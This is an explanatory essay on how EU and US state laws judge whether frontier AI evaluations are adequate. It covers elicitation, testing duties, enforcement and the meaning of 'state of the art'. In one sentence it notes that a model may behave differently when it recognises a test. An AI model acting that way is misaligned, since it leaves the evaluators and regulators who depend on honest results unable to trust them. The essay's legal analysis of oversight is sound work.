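# How the law decides whether an AI model evaluation was good enough

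## What the law requires to be tested, and who judges the test

A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, to help people judge the risk it poses. AI companies first ran these tests voluntarily, largely to find out whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) adopted laws governing these tests for developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models.

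The EU's AI Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art. The American statutes mostly require a developer to write down how it tests for severe risks, publish the document and follow it. None of these laws names a test that a developer must run or a score that a model must stay under, so even after a developer runs a test and reports the result, it may be unclear whether the test was good enough. Deciding that requires a standard of adequacy, which separates a good-enough evaluation from one that breaches the duty. Lawmakers can base this standard on the state of the art, the documents of standards bodies, codes of practice, the developer's own written promises, or the care that a reasonable person would take.

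### From a threat to a decision

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities usually follow the same order. The developer starts from a threat, which is a way a model could contribute to serious harm, such as helping an attacker get into a power company's network. Nobody can stage the harm itself, so the evaluators choose tasks that stand in for it, such as finding a flaw in a practice server or writing code that exploits the flaw. They then try to bring out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. This can involve better prompts, tools such as a command line, more computing time, or fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the work. The evaluators run the model, count its successes, and compare this score with a threshold that the developer has chosen as the sign of danger. The developer then decides whether to release the model, release it with added safeguards, or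 hold it back.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, and how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The section does not mention elicitation, though elicitation can change a score substantially.

A high score is better evidence that a model has an ability than a low score is that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a practice server, it has the ability to do so, unless the answers had leaked or the scoring was faulty. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the test may not have brought the ability out. The evaluators may have withheld tools that any real attacker would supply. They may also have counted refusals caused by the model's safety training as failures, although a refusal reveals little about skill.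 A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The cautious reading of a score is that the model can do at least this much under these conditions. Concluding that the model is safe requires a further argument that nobody likely to misuse it would get much more out of it than the evaluators did.

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a new model on 100 cyberattack tasks for two weeks, using simple prompts. The model solves 12, well below the developer's own danger threshold of 30. Later, an outside team gives the model tools and fine-tunes it, and it solves 41 of the same tasks.

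Chance is a poor explanation for the gap, which came from elicitation. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of the attacks that matter, 12 successes are consistent with a true success rate of roughly 7 to 20 percent (at the 95 percent confidence level), and 30 percent is well outside that range. Adding more tasks of the same kind would only have given the developer a more precise estimate of how often the model succeeds with simple prompts.

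The 41 does not settle the legal question, though. The outside team worked later and may have used techniques that did not exist when the developer ran its test. Fine-tuning may be impossible for an ordinary customer who uses the model through a website, but easy for a thief who has copied the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Whether the developer tested inadequately or was just unlucky depends on what the law required at the time.

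### The duties as they stand in December 2026

Of the four laws, the AI Act imposes the most direct duty to test. Its Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk ("systemic-risk models"), which the European Commission describes as models that are very capable or that have a significant impact on the EU's internal market for other reasons. Their providers must perform model evaluation "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the ...". This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR, puts the practical threshold at 10^25 computing operations used in training, unless the Commission's AI Office grants a waiver.

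The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, after most commentary on the Act had appeared. The main delay concerns high-risk AI systems, a different category from systemic-risk models. The duty to evaluate systemic-risk models had applied since August 2025, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, records that they rolled back nothing already in force.

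California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois act all require a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a "frontier AI framework", its own account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. New York's governor signed the amendment that finalized the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California's law requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* keeps California's wording and adds a yearly independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor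 signed the act on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws.

| Law | Dates | Who owes the main duty | Words on the quality of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Applies since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Providers of systemic-risk models, in practice from 10^25 training operations | "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" |
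| SB 53, California | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers with a model above 10^26 training operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | None for the test itself; the framework describes how the developer "approaches" assessment |
| RAISE Act, New York State Senate text | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California | None for the test itself; the framework describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" assessment |
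| AI Safety Measures Act, Illinois General Assembly | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start 1 January 2028 | As in California | None for the test itself; the audit follows "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |

The terms in the last column require less of the tests themselves than they appear to. New York's "in detail" applies to the description, so a developer could describe a superficial test at great length. The legislature's opening findings mention developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but findings explain why a legislature acted and do not themselves impose that duty. In Illinois, the quality terms apply to the auditor's work. All three states require only a description of how the developer incorporates technical standards and industry best practices.

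All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that relies on a weak test to announce that "this model poses no serious cyber risk" could have to defend the announcement as reasonable, and presumably the test as well.

The laws also differ on which dangers matter. In New York and Illinois, catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model that evades its developer's or user's control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human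 oversight. Kodama and Chen list the same kinds of danger for California. For Europe, they use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code), a voluntary document that sets out how a provider can comply with the Act. The Code covers the same four types of weapon, loss of control, harmful manipulation and cyber offence, and its cyber category does not require the model to act alone. In the invented case, the 100 tasks are therefore relevant in Europe even if they measure help to a human hacker, while under the American definitions they count mainly to the extent that the model carries out the attack by itself.

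Legal theory distinguishes rules from open-ended standards, which explains much of the table. With a rule, the lawmaker fixes the content in advance, as with a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour or a named test with a passing score. With an open-ended standard, such as a duty to drive "reasonably", the content is settled only when someone applies it to the facts. The AI statutes use rules to define whom they cover (10^26 operations, $500 million) and when reports are due (72 hours for a critical safety incident in New York). They set only an open-ended standard for the quality of the test, or none at all. "State of the art" has no definite content until someone establishes which techniques existed at the time and which of them mattered. The threshold of 30 in the invented case looks like a rule, but the developer wrote it. Under the American statutes the developer may also revise it, as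 long as it publishes any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Lawyers have long argued over whether rules or standards work better, and the question is more pressing when the science changes quickly.

### Who decides whether the test was good enough

If the wording leaves open what must be tested, much depends on who decides, and under the American statutes that is initially the developer. It selects the tasks, does the elicitation, sets the threshold and decides whether to deploy. The public sees summaries of the assessments and their results, and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In the invented case, an outsider might learn that the model scored 12 against a threshold of 30, but not that the prompts were simple.

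Outside assessors can correct for this, though their jobs vary widely. Kodama and Chen explain that, under the Code, a signatory should have qualified independent evaluators test each new model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and should give them adequate access, time and resources. These evaluators can produce their own scores. The qualifications they need were still unsettled in the summer of 2026. In its *Call for participants* (2026), dated 12 June, the European Commission sought experts for a workshop to help the AI Office develop independence and qualification requirements.

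The Illinois auditor has a narrower task, which is to check compliance with the act's section on frameworks. The audit report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied". The auditor and the developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, payment may not depend on the findings, and the auditor sees unredacted material. But the act doesn't tell the auditor to run the tests again. If the developer of the invented model had promised two weeks of simple prompts in its framework, an auditor could find that it had done exactly what it promised. New York is building something closer to a public tester. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT, the state office in charge of the act, review companies' frameworks.

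Regulators' powers are strongest in Europe. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can request technical documentation, demand corrective steps, issue fines and, more unusually, run evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the official text as amended, the Office may test a model itself when the information it has gathered is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this and request access to the model, including its source code. Before asking for access, the Office may open a "structured dialogue" about the provider's internal testing. A regulator with these powers could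 itself produce the 41 in the invented case.

The Office has started by requesting information, and sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, noted that the requests followed several high-profile hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself, then require corrective measures, and in serious cases restrict the model's availability in the EU. Fines run up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, and Mondaq ties them to intentional or negligent breaches. Negligence is the more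 relevant of the two for weak evaluations, because few developers will have tested badly on purpose.

American regulators have fewer means of judging a test. California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models, by default every three months, but section 22757.12 gives it no power to rerun a test. In New York, DIGIT can write regulations and the Attorney General brings the cases. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

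The New York Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The grounds are failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with one's own framework. California's list is nearly identical, with a ceiling of $1 million per violation. Neither list includes running a poor evaluation, so a state's lawyers would have to bring the complaint about the 12 out of 100 under one of the listed grounds. In the EU, a provider can challenge a Commission fine before the Court of Justice, which would have to decide what Article 55 required.

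The RAISE Act gives private parties no right to sue over violations, but it leaves rights and remedies under existing law intact. Someone injured by a model's cyberattack could still sue the developer for negligence, and the court would then ask whether the developer had tested with reasonable care, whatever its framework required.

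## Duties to follow a process and duties to reach a result

A court deciding a negligence claim would look at how the developer behaved, so a careful developer could win its case even though its model had done terrible damage. The law could instead judge the developer by the outcome. Lawyers in the civil-law tradition, particularly in France, call these two kinds of duty obligations of means and obligations of result. An obligation of means is a duty to make a proper effort, like a doctor's duty to a patient. An obligation of result is a duty to achieve a particular outcome, like a carrier's duty to deliver a parcel.

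The difference matters most when someone has to prove a breach. The owner of a lost parcel only has to show that it never arrived, and the carrier is then liable unless it can point to an outside event that it could not have prevented. A patient who stays ill must still show that the treatment fell below what a competent doctor would have provided.

With AI evaluations, "result" could mean a safe model or an accurate test. In the invented case, the developer measured 12 against a danger threshold of 30, and an outside team later got 41. Under a duty to measure accurately, the developer would be in breach if the model could already have reached 41 at the time, however hard the developer had tried. Under a duty to release only safe models, the 12 would matter only as evidence of what the model might do in the world. Under a duty of effort, breach would depend on whether simple prompts were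 good enough.

### Planning, acting and output

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts regulation by the stage of a company's work that it governs. Technology-based regulation governs the company's actions by prescribing a device or a series of steps. Performance-based regulation governs the output, such as workers' exposure to a chemical, and leaves the method to the company. Management-based regulation governs planning. The company must study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them, and usually must also follow the plan.

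| Type of regulation | What a version for AI evaluations could require | What an enforcer would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-based | Fine-tune the model and give it a command line before the cyber tests | The developer skipped a step |
| Performance-based | Release no model that solves more than 30 of these 100 tasks | The model solves more than 30 |
| Management-based | Write a plan for finding out whether the model is dangerous, and follow it | The plan lacks a required part, or the developer departed from it |

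The performance-based version is less simple than it looks, because the same model solved 12 tasks or 41 depending on the elicitation. A limit on the score means little unless the law also specifies how to measure it, and that specification is a technology-based rule. The management-based version is easy to enforce against a developer that broke a clear promise, but much harder to enforce against one that wrote a complete but bad plan and followed it faithfully.

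Coglianese and Lazer argue that technology-based rules suit industries in which companies work in similar ways and the technology is stable, while performance-based rules need an output that the government can measure cheaply. Where neither kind of rule fits, they see a strong case for management-based regulation.

Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI is such a case, because its designs and uses vary too much and change too fast for uniform design standards or performance tests. They make an exception for narrow tools such as a car's AI-assisted brakes, for which the ordinary brake test still works. Their argument covers AI in general, and the point about variety is weaker for frontier developers, who are few and build broadly similar models. But the technology still changes fast and its output is still hard to measure, which is probably enough to support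 their conclusion.

### SB 53, the Code and SB 1047

SB 53 is almost purely management-based regulation. A developer can breach it by leaving one of the ten topics that California lists out of its framework, or by not following the framework it wrote, but a poor approach is not in itself a breach.

Even so, SB 53 is stricter than some older planning laws. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act made companies plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but did not make them carry out the plans, which stayed confidential. The theory was that a company forced to look for savings would find some and act on them out of self-interest. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80 percent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

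Self-interest may discourage companies from testing AI. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a company under no legal pressure plans only if the payoff it expects from acting on the plan, E(M), exceeds the cost of planning, C. Suppose planning has a 10 percent chance of uncovering a saving of $1 million. E(M) is then $100,000, and planning is worthwhile if it costs less than that. Now add a 10 percent chance of uncovering a hazard that the regulator will force the company to fix for $2 million. E(M) drops to −$100,000, so the company would avoid planning even if it were free. If planning costs $50,000, the company will plan only when the expected penalty for not planning exceeds $150,000. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so a $1 million fine with a 10 percent chance of detection would be too small, at $100,000.

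A dangerous-capability test is a search of this kind. A high score may force the developer to delay a release or pay for more safeguards, so a duty to act on the results gives it a reason to test less rigorously, unless the law also penalizes lax testing. For companies with weak incentives both to plan and to follow through, Coglianese and Lazer propose enforcing both. California does this, but a developer faces little legal risk if it promises little and does what it promised.

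The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) comes closer to imposing a duty to reach a result. Under Commitment 4, a signatory sets criteria for acceptable systemic risk, determines whether its model's risks are acceptable, and decides on that basis whether to go on developing, selling or using the model. Commitment 5 adds safety measures to "ensure" that the risks are acceptable. This resembles a duty to reach a result because the risks themselves must be acceptable, but the signatory sets the criteria. An enforcer could easily prove that a signatory had set no criteria, but would need evidence about the model to prove that a documented decision was wrong. If the criterion in the invented case was a score below 30, the outside team's score of 41 would be such evidence.

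SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. A developer could have fully followed its own safety protocol and still broken that ban, so of the three this duty comes nearest to an obligation of result. But an enforcer would have had to prove a probability of harm, and no instrument measures that probability the way a meter measures emissions from a chimney. The parties would therefore have ended up arguing about the quality of the tests. The word "unreasonable" and the bill's separate duty of reasonable care would also have made the developer's conduct relevant.

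### The ban on "nudification" systems

In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The ban comes with an unusually explicit test for whether safeguards are adequate, which combines effort and result.

Under the new Article 5(1a), a provider breaks the ban by placing on the market a system intended to produce such material. A provider of a general-purpose image tool can also break it if the tool meets two conditions. First, the material must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification of the system. Second, the system must lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and correct observed or reported misuse. An enforcer who gets the tool to produce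 a banned image several times must therefore still prove that it lacked these safeguards. Those who use such a system break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making the material.

Under Recital 12, part of the explanatory preamble, adequate safeguards must align with state-of-the-art measures and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material in each specific case. These conditions concern means and results respectively. A company that installs the same filters as its competitors meets the first condition but fails the second if ordinary users keep getting around the filters.

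A company with an unusual filter that works well may be in a stronger position than the recital first suggests. The recital describes measures as adequate "if" they meet both conditions, not "only if" they do, and the article does not mention the state of the art. The two texts are also in some tension, because the article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital requires only a sufficient reduction in its likelihood. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles, so a provider that relies on the recital's softer wording takes a risk.

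The recital's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs, restricting use and detecting abuse. The law firm William Fry infers in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) that a provider relying on contract terms alone would struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate. The duty to correct misuse varies with how the provider distributes the system. A company that runs its tool through a website can follow up on abuse and report it, but this is much harder for a company that has published the model for anyone to download.

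Neither text requires the provider to run tests, but it's hard to see how a provider could "demonstrably" prevent anything without them. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 varied attempts to obtain a banned image and all of them fail. If the attempts are a fair sample of what users will try, the true success rate is probably below 0.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. If users made 10,000 such attempts a day, they could still obtain up to 30 images daily. The Omnibus gives no number for "sufficiently". Testing for child sexual abuse material may also produce illegal images. Under Recital 13, the ban should not prevent legitimate red-teaming (adversarial testing) where national law provides a defence.

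The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices do not cover the new bans, as Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out. For now, providers must meet the test without final guidance on what it means.

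### What planning duties have achieved elsewhere

Fourteen American states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time and compared those under such laws with those elsewhere. Plants under the planning laws cut the total weight of their toxic releases by more than the others did, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

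The comparison helps avoid mistaking a national trend for an effect of the laws. It does less to rule out that the fourteen states were becoming stricter in other ways. Another limitation is that the plants reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a paper on pollution-prevention plans, notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

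There are more figures on food safety, but they come from weaker study designs. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry plants to identify where in their process they could control contamination, set a limit at each point, monitor it and keep records. Coglianese and Lazer report that *Salmonella* then became about 10 to 60 percent less common, depending on the product. Illness from seven bacteria that the government tracks fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. These are before-and-after figures with no comparison group. The department had also set performance standards for *Salmonella* alongside the planning duty, and those standards may have contributed as much to the improvement as the plans did.

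Many of the plans were poor. The department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, slightly under 1 percent of those it inspects, and found significant violations in 44. In 42 of them, the plant had not finished analysing its hazards, the step on which the rest of the plan depends. Government inspectors were present at every plant, but they could judge only whether the plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was sound. The Illinois auditor of AI frameworks may be similarly limited to judging whether a developer followed its framework.

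### Paperwork and rare catastrophes

Critics say that duties like these mainly produce paperwork, and fish processing is a good example. The US Food and Drug Administration inspected each processor once a year, and about half the time the production line it had chosen was not running, so the inspector just read the records. Planning duties make sense because a company knows its hazards better than the government does, but that same knowledge lets it leave out a hazard that no inspector would find, and it has an incentive to do so. An AI developer that suspects fine-tuning would unlock a dangerous skill can write a plan that does not include fine-tuning.

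The usual reply is that, for rare catastrophes, the law has no result to measure until it is too late. Coglianese and Lazer make this point about chemical accidents. Suppose one AI developer's models carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year and another's carry a 1 in 50 chance. The first developer has a 99 percent chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and the second, though twenty times as dangerous, has an 82 percent chance. A regulator who waited ten years for results would probably see no catastrophe from either.

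This is a good reason to regulate the process, but it does not show that the process works. If nobody can observe the risk rising, there is also no way to observe whether the plans reduce it. The meat inspectors, by contrast, could count *Salmonella* before and after.

Evaluations are easier to check than catastrophes, though, because a second team can repeat them. If the AI Office repeated the test and got 41, it would have direct evidence about the first test without waiting for an attack.

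AI regulators also have far fewer companies to watch. The federal rule on chemical process safety covers more than 25,000 facilities, which is too many to review every plan in advance. Canada's better-funded regulator approves fish processors' plans in advance, while its American counterpart does not. Because there are so few frontier developers, a regulator with the right staff could read every testing plan before the developer used it. SB 53 doesn't require such a review, so a developer can publish its framework and start using it without anyone's approval.

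## What "state of the art" means in a legal duty

In the EU, regulators judge testing plans for the most capable AI models against the state of the art, a term that the AI Act never defines. Legislators like such terms because they let a duty keep up with technology without an amendment. But how much the duty demands depends on who has to accept a method before it counts as state of the art. A test that every laboratory already runs is easy to identify but may be out of date, while one that a single research group published last month may be much better or may not work at all.

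### Three levels in German law

German lawyers approach this with a scale that became well known through a dispute over a nuclear reactor. In December 1972, the authorities granted a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution in light of "existing scientific knowledge and technology". An appeal court doubted that parliament could leave such an important decision to such general wording, and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), that court upheld the wording and compared it with two less demanding phrases that parliament could have chosen.

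| Phrase in the law | Whose acceptance counts | What it might require in the invented cyber case |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Most practitioners in the field | Give the model tools, if most evaluators already do so |
| State of the art | No general acceptance needed; the agency or court works out what the leading methods can do | Fine-tune the model, if capable teams have shown that this works, even if most evaluators skip it |
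| State of science and technology | No acceptance by practitioners needed; the latest scientific knowledge decides | Deal with any hidden ability that current research gives reason to expect, even if nobody has a tool for finding it |

At the lowest level, a judge can find out what most practising engineers think, but, as the court noted, this majority lags behind the technology. At the next level, "state of the art" does not require general recognition or practical confirmation, but it makes the relevant facts harder to establish. According to the German text of the judgment, the authorities then have to enter the engineers' disputes themselves. At the top level, the authorities must refuse the licence if science calls for a precaution that nobody can yet carry out. An AI law written that way would block a model's release whenever research gave good reason to fear an ability that no existing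 test could rule out.

The court also defended the use of open terms. It accepted that they make agencies and courts supply the content that parliament left out. But it thought that rigid safety rules, if parliament could write them at all, would hold back both technical development and protection. It added that the tolerable probability of an accident falls as the possible harm grows. By the same reasoning, a rough test might be acceptable for a minor risk but not for the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon.

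EU courts interpret EU terms independently of national law, so the German scale can serve as a comparison but does not bind them. EU legislation gives them little guidance. *SMART* (2022), a paper on judging how mature security technologies are, found that EU laws commonly require state-of-the-art IT security without giving a binding definition.

### Data security and defective products

Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to protect personal data with "appropriate" measures. The state of the art is only one factor in deciding what is appropriate. *Building Resilience in Cybersecurity* (2022) lists the others as implementation costs and the nature, scope, circumstances and purposes of the processing, and notes that the law does not specify these terms further. Article 32 names testing as one of the measures, according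 to *Risks and Compliance with the EU's Core Cyber Security Legislation* (2025). A small clinic could therefore argue that a cheaper, slightly older way of testing its systems was appropriate for the data it held. The provider of a systemic-risk model would find that argument harder to make, because Article 55 of the AI Act requires protocols and tools "reflecting" the state of the art and does not mention cost.

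Product liability law gives a similar phrase a much stricter meaning. Under a 1985 directive, which a new one replaces on 9 December 2026, the maker of a defective product is liable even if it was not at fault. It can avoid liability by proving that the "state of scientific and technical knowledge" when it put the product into circulation did not allow the defect to be discovered. The UK's version of this defence depended on what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". The European Commission sued the UK because it thought this version turned strict liability into liability for negligence.

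In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice held that the defence concerns the most advanced knowledge at the time, regardless of the industry's safety practices or what the particular producer knew. That knowledge must have been "accessible", and the court left national courts to define that term. It dismissed the case because the Commission had not shown that British courts would read their statute in a way that conflicted with the directive.

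The Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, had illustrated accessibility with two researchers doing similar work. One works at an American university and publishes in an international English-language journal, and the other works in Manchuria and publishes in Chinese in a local journal. A European producer should know of the first researcher's findings but perhaps not the second's. According to Mondaq's *hepatitis c judgment*, both sides in later English litigation over blood infected with hepatitis C accepted this reading, agreeing that the defence refers to the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, provided it was accessible.

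A court interpreting Article 55 might settle on a lower level, because the wording differs and the judges in 1997 were interpreting an exception to strict liability. A generous reading of that exception would have undermined the liability itself. But the limits of time and accessibility fit AI evaluations well. In the invented case, if published papers already explained how to fine-tune a model for cyberattacks, the developer could not excuse its score of 12 out of 100 by saying that it had not read them. If the outside team invented its technique afterwards, its score of 41 would not show that the developer had fallen short.

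### Two phrases in the AI Act

For high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the AI Act refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art. Article 55, on systemic-risk models, leaves out "generally acknowledged" and requires "standardised" protocols and tools.

The Commission has defined "state of the art" in its request to Europe's standards bodies, which are writing technical standards for the Act. In the definition quoted by *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), it is a developed stage of technical capability that rests on consolidated findings and "is accepted as good practice in technology". It need not include research that is still experimental. The words about good practice appear to be a late addition, since the December 2022 draft quoted in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino,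 2023) lacks them. These words bring the definition close to the lowest German level.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino found the draft vague "to the point of being circular". The proposed Act treated harmonised standards (European technical standards that the Commission requests) as a reflection of the state of the art, but it was unclear whether standards had to match the state of the art or determined it. They add that in medical device regulation, the term seems to mean something like current good practice in industry. Companies can at least find out what that practice is. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains that legislators expected the experts who write technical standards to fill in the methods and update them as the state of the art changes.

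The missing words in Article 55 suggest that a method can count as state of the art before most of the field has acknowledged it. That is probably the better reading, because the same legislators used the longer phrase when they wanted it, and because the newest models may have abilities that older methods miss. But the word "standardised" supports a stricter reading. If it means that a standards body has adopted the method, then only widely accepted methods qualify, and they will often be somewhat out of date by the time a committee approves them. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that the Act makes evaluation a legal duty "without stabilizing its technical meaning", so providers have to define it themselves while methods are still in dispute.

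But a procedure can also be standardised in the sense that its steps are fixed, written down and repeatable. A team could invent an elicitation technique, document it and run it identically on five models within a month, long before any standards body discussed it. On this reading, a method can be both standardised and at the forefront. The protocol can even stay fixed while the technique used changes, for example if it requires evaluators to use the strongest published fine-tuning method without naming one.

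The Code fits this second meaning better. It requires evaluations to be reproducible, and it lists technical standards as only one way to show this, alongside peer review, reproduction by independent third parties, and giving the AI Office the test data and code. It also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which nobody can fully script in advance. A provider that ran only standardised tests might satisfy the wording of Article 55 and still fall short of the Code. Enforcement of Article 55 has only just begun, so a court ruling on the wording is probably years away.

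### The Code's own scale

The glossary of the EU AI Office's Code defines "best practice" as whatever providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks at a given time. "State of the art" is the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". "Appropriate" is the broadest term, covering any measure that is suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk, whether best practice, state of the art or something more innovative.

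Best practice resembles the lowest German level, except that it depends on acceptance by a very small group. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. If those companies all accepted simple prompts as the best method, simple prompts would be best practice, even if outside researchers disagreed. A duty to meet the state of the art guards against this because it requires more than the providers' consensus.

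The Code's "state of the art" is therefore much more demanding than the Commission's definition for standards bodies, which is closer to what the Code calls best practice. Signatories have chosen to meet the Code's stricter standard. A provider that has not signed could argue that Article 55 requires only accepted good practice, although that argument is weaker because the article does not include the words "generally acknowledged". By its own terms, the Code is a guide, and signing it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

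Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods for model evaluations, including elicitation, and for modelling and estimating risk. For other tasks, such as writing scenarios of harm and monitoring a model after release, the methods need only be "appropriate". But under the first recital, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art too, "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with a less advanced method.

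This exception spares providers elaborate testing that would add nothing. For example, the provider of a model that generates only video could rule out some cyber risks just by showing that the model cannot produce code. Ordinary test scores will rarely be enough, because even a model that scores zero with simple prompts might do better after fine-tuning.

It is also unclear whether the exception covers model evaluations. The recital refers to "appropriate" measures, while the provision on evaluations requires them to be "at least state-of-the-art" and mentions no exception. The Code has a separate, lighter route for models that are no riskier than one already judged safe, but even there the quick benchmarks used to compare the two models must be at least state of the art. A signatory that relied on the recital to justify an outdated test would therefore be taking a risk.

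Another recital also supports a signatory that prefers an unusual method, because it recognises alternatives that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently as advances in the state of the art. The signatory must demonstrate that its method meets this standard, keep a record of why it chose a given method, and show the record to the AI Office on request.

### Who decides where the forefront is

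The Code's definition does not specify who decides which methods are at the forefront. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) argues that the wider expert community, not providers alone, should settle this through scientific discussion. Marta Ziosi, one of the paper's 17 authors, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter.

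Their argument starts from the definitions. Best practice is what providers accept, and the state of the art has to go beyond it, so acceptance by providers cannot also be the test for the state of the art. The Future Society (2026), in a summary of the same title, adds that anyone can advance the forefront if the evidence is robust, for instance because a method has passed peer review or independent teams have reproduced its results. The memo proposes three criteria:

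- **Availability:** providers can actually adopt the method, so it is more than an aspiration.
- **Proportionality:** the method strikes the best balance between effectiveness and burden.
- **Verifiability:** independent people can check the claims made for it, using documented methods and, for empirical tests, reproducible results.

Availability keeps the duty below the top German level, since a test that nobody can yet perform would not count.

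The argument convincingly rules out the providers as sole judges, but that does not make the expert community the judge. A court, a standards body or the AI Office could also fill that role. In the *Kalkar* judgment, agencies and courts had to specify what open terms mean. The memo proposes a similar procedure. Experts and providers would look for gaps in current practice and submit evidence for better methods. The AI Office would then assess the submissions, with help from the Act's scientific panel where necessary, and decide on and announce any change.

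EU courts would probably give the AI Office some latitude. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) cites a line of cases beginning with *TU München* (1991), in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission needs a "power of appraisal" when a procedure involves complex technical evaluations. But the latitude has limits, and in that same case, about a university's claim to import an electron microscope duty-free, the Court struck down the Commission's decision, partly because the experts the Commission had consulted lacked the necessary technical knowledge.

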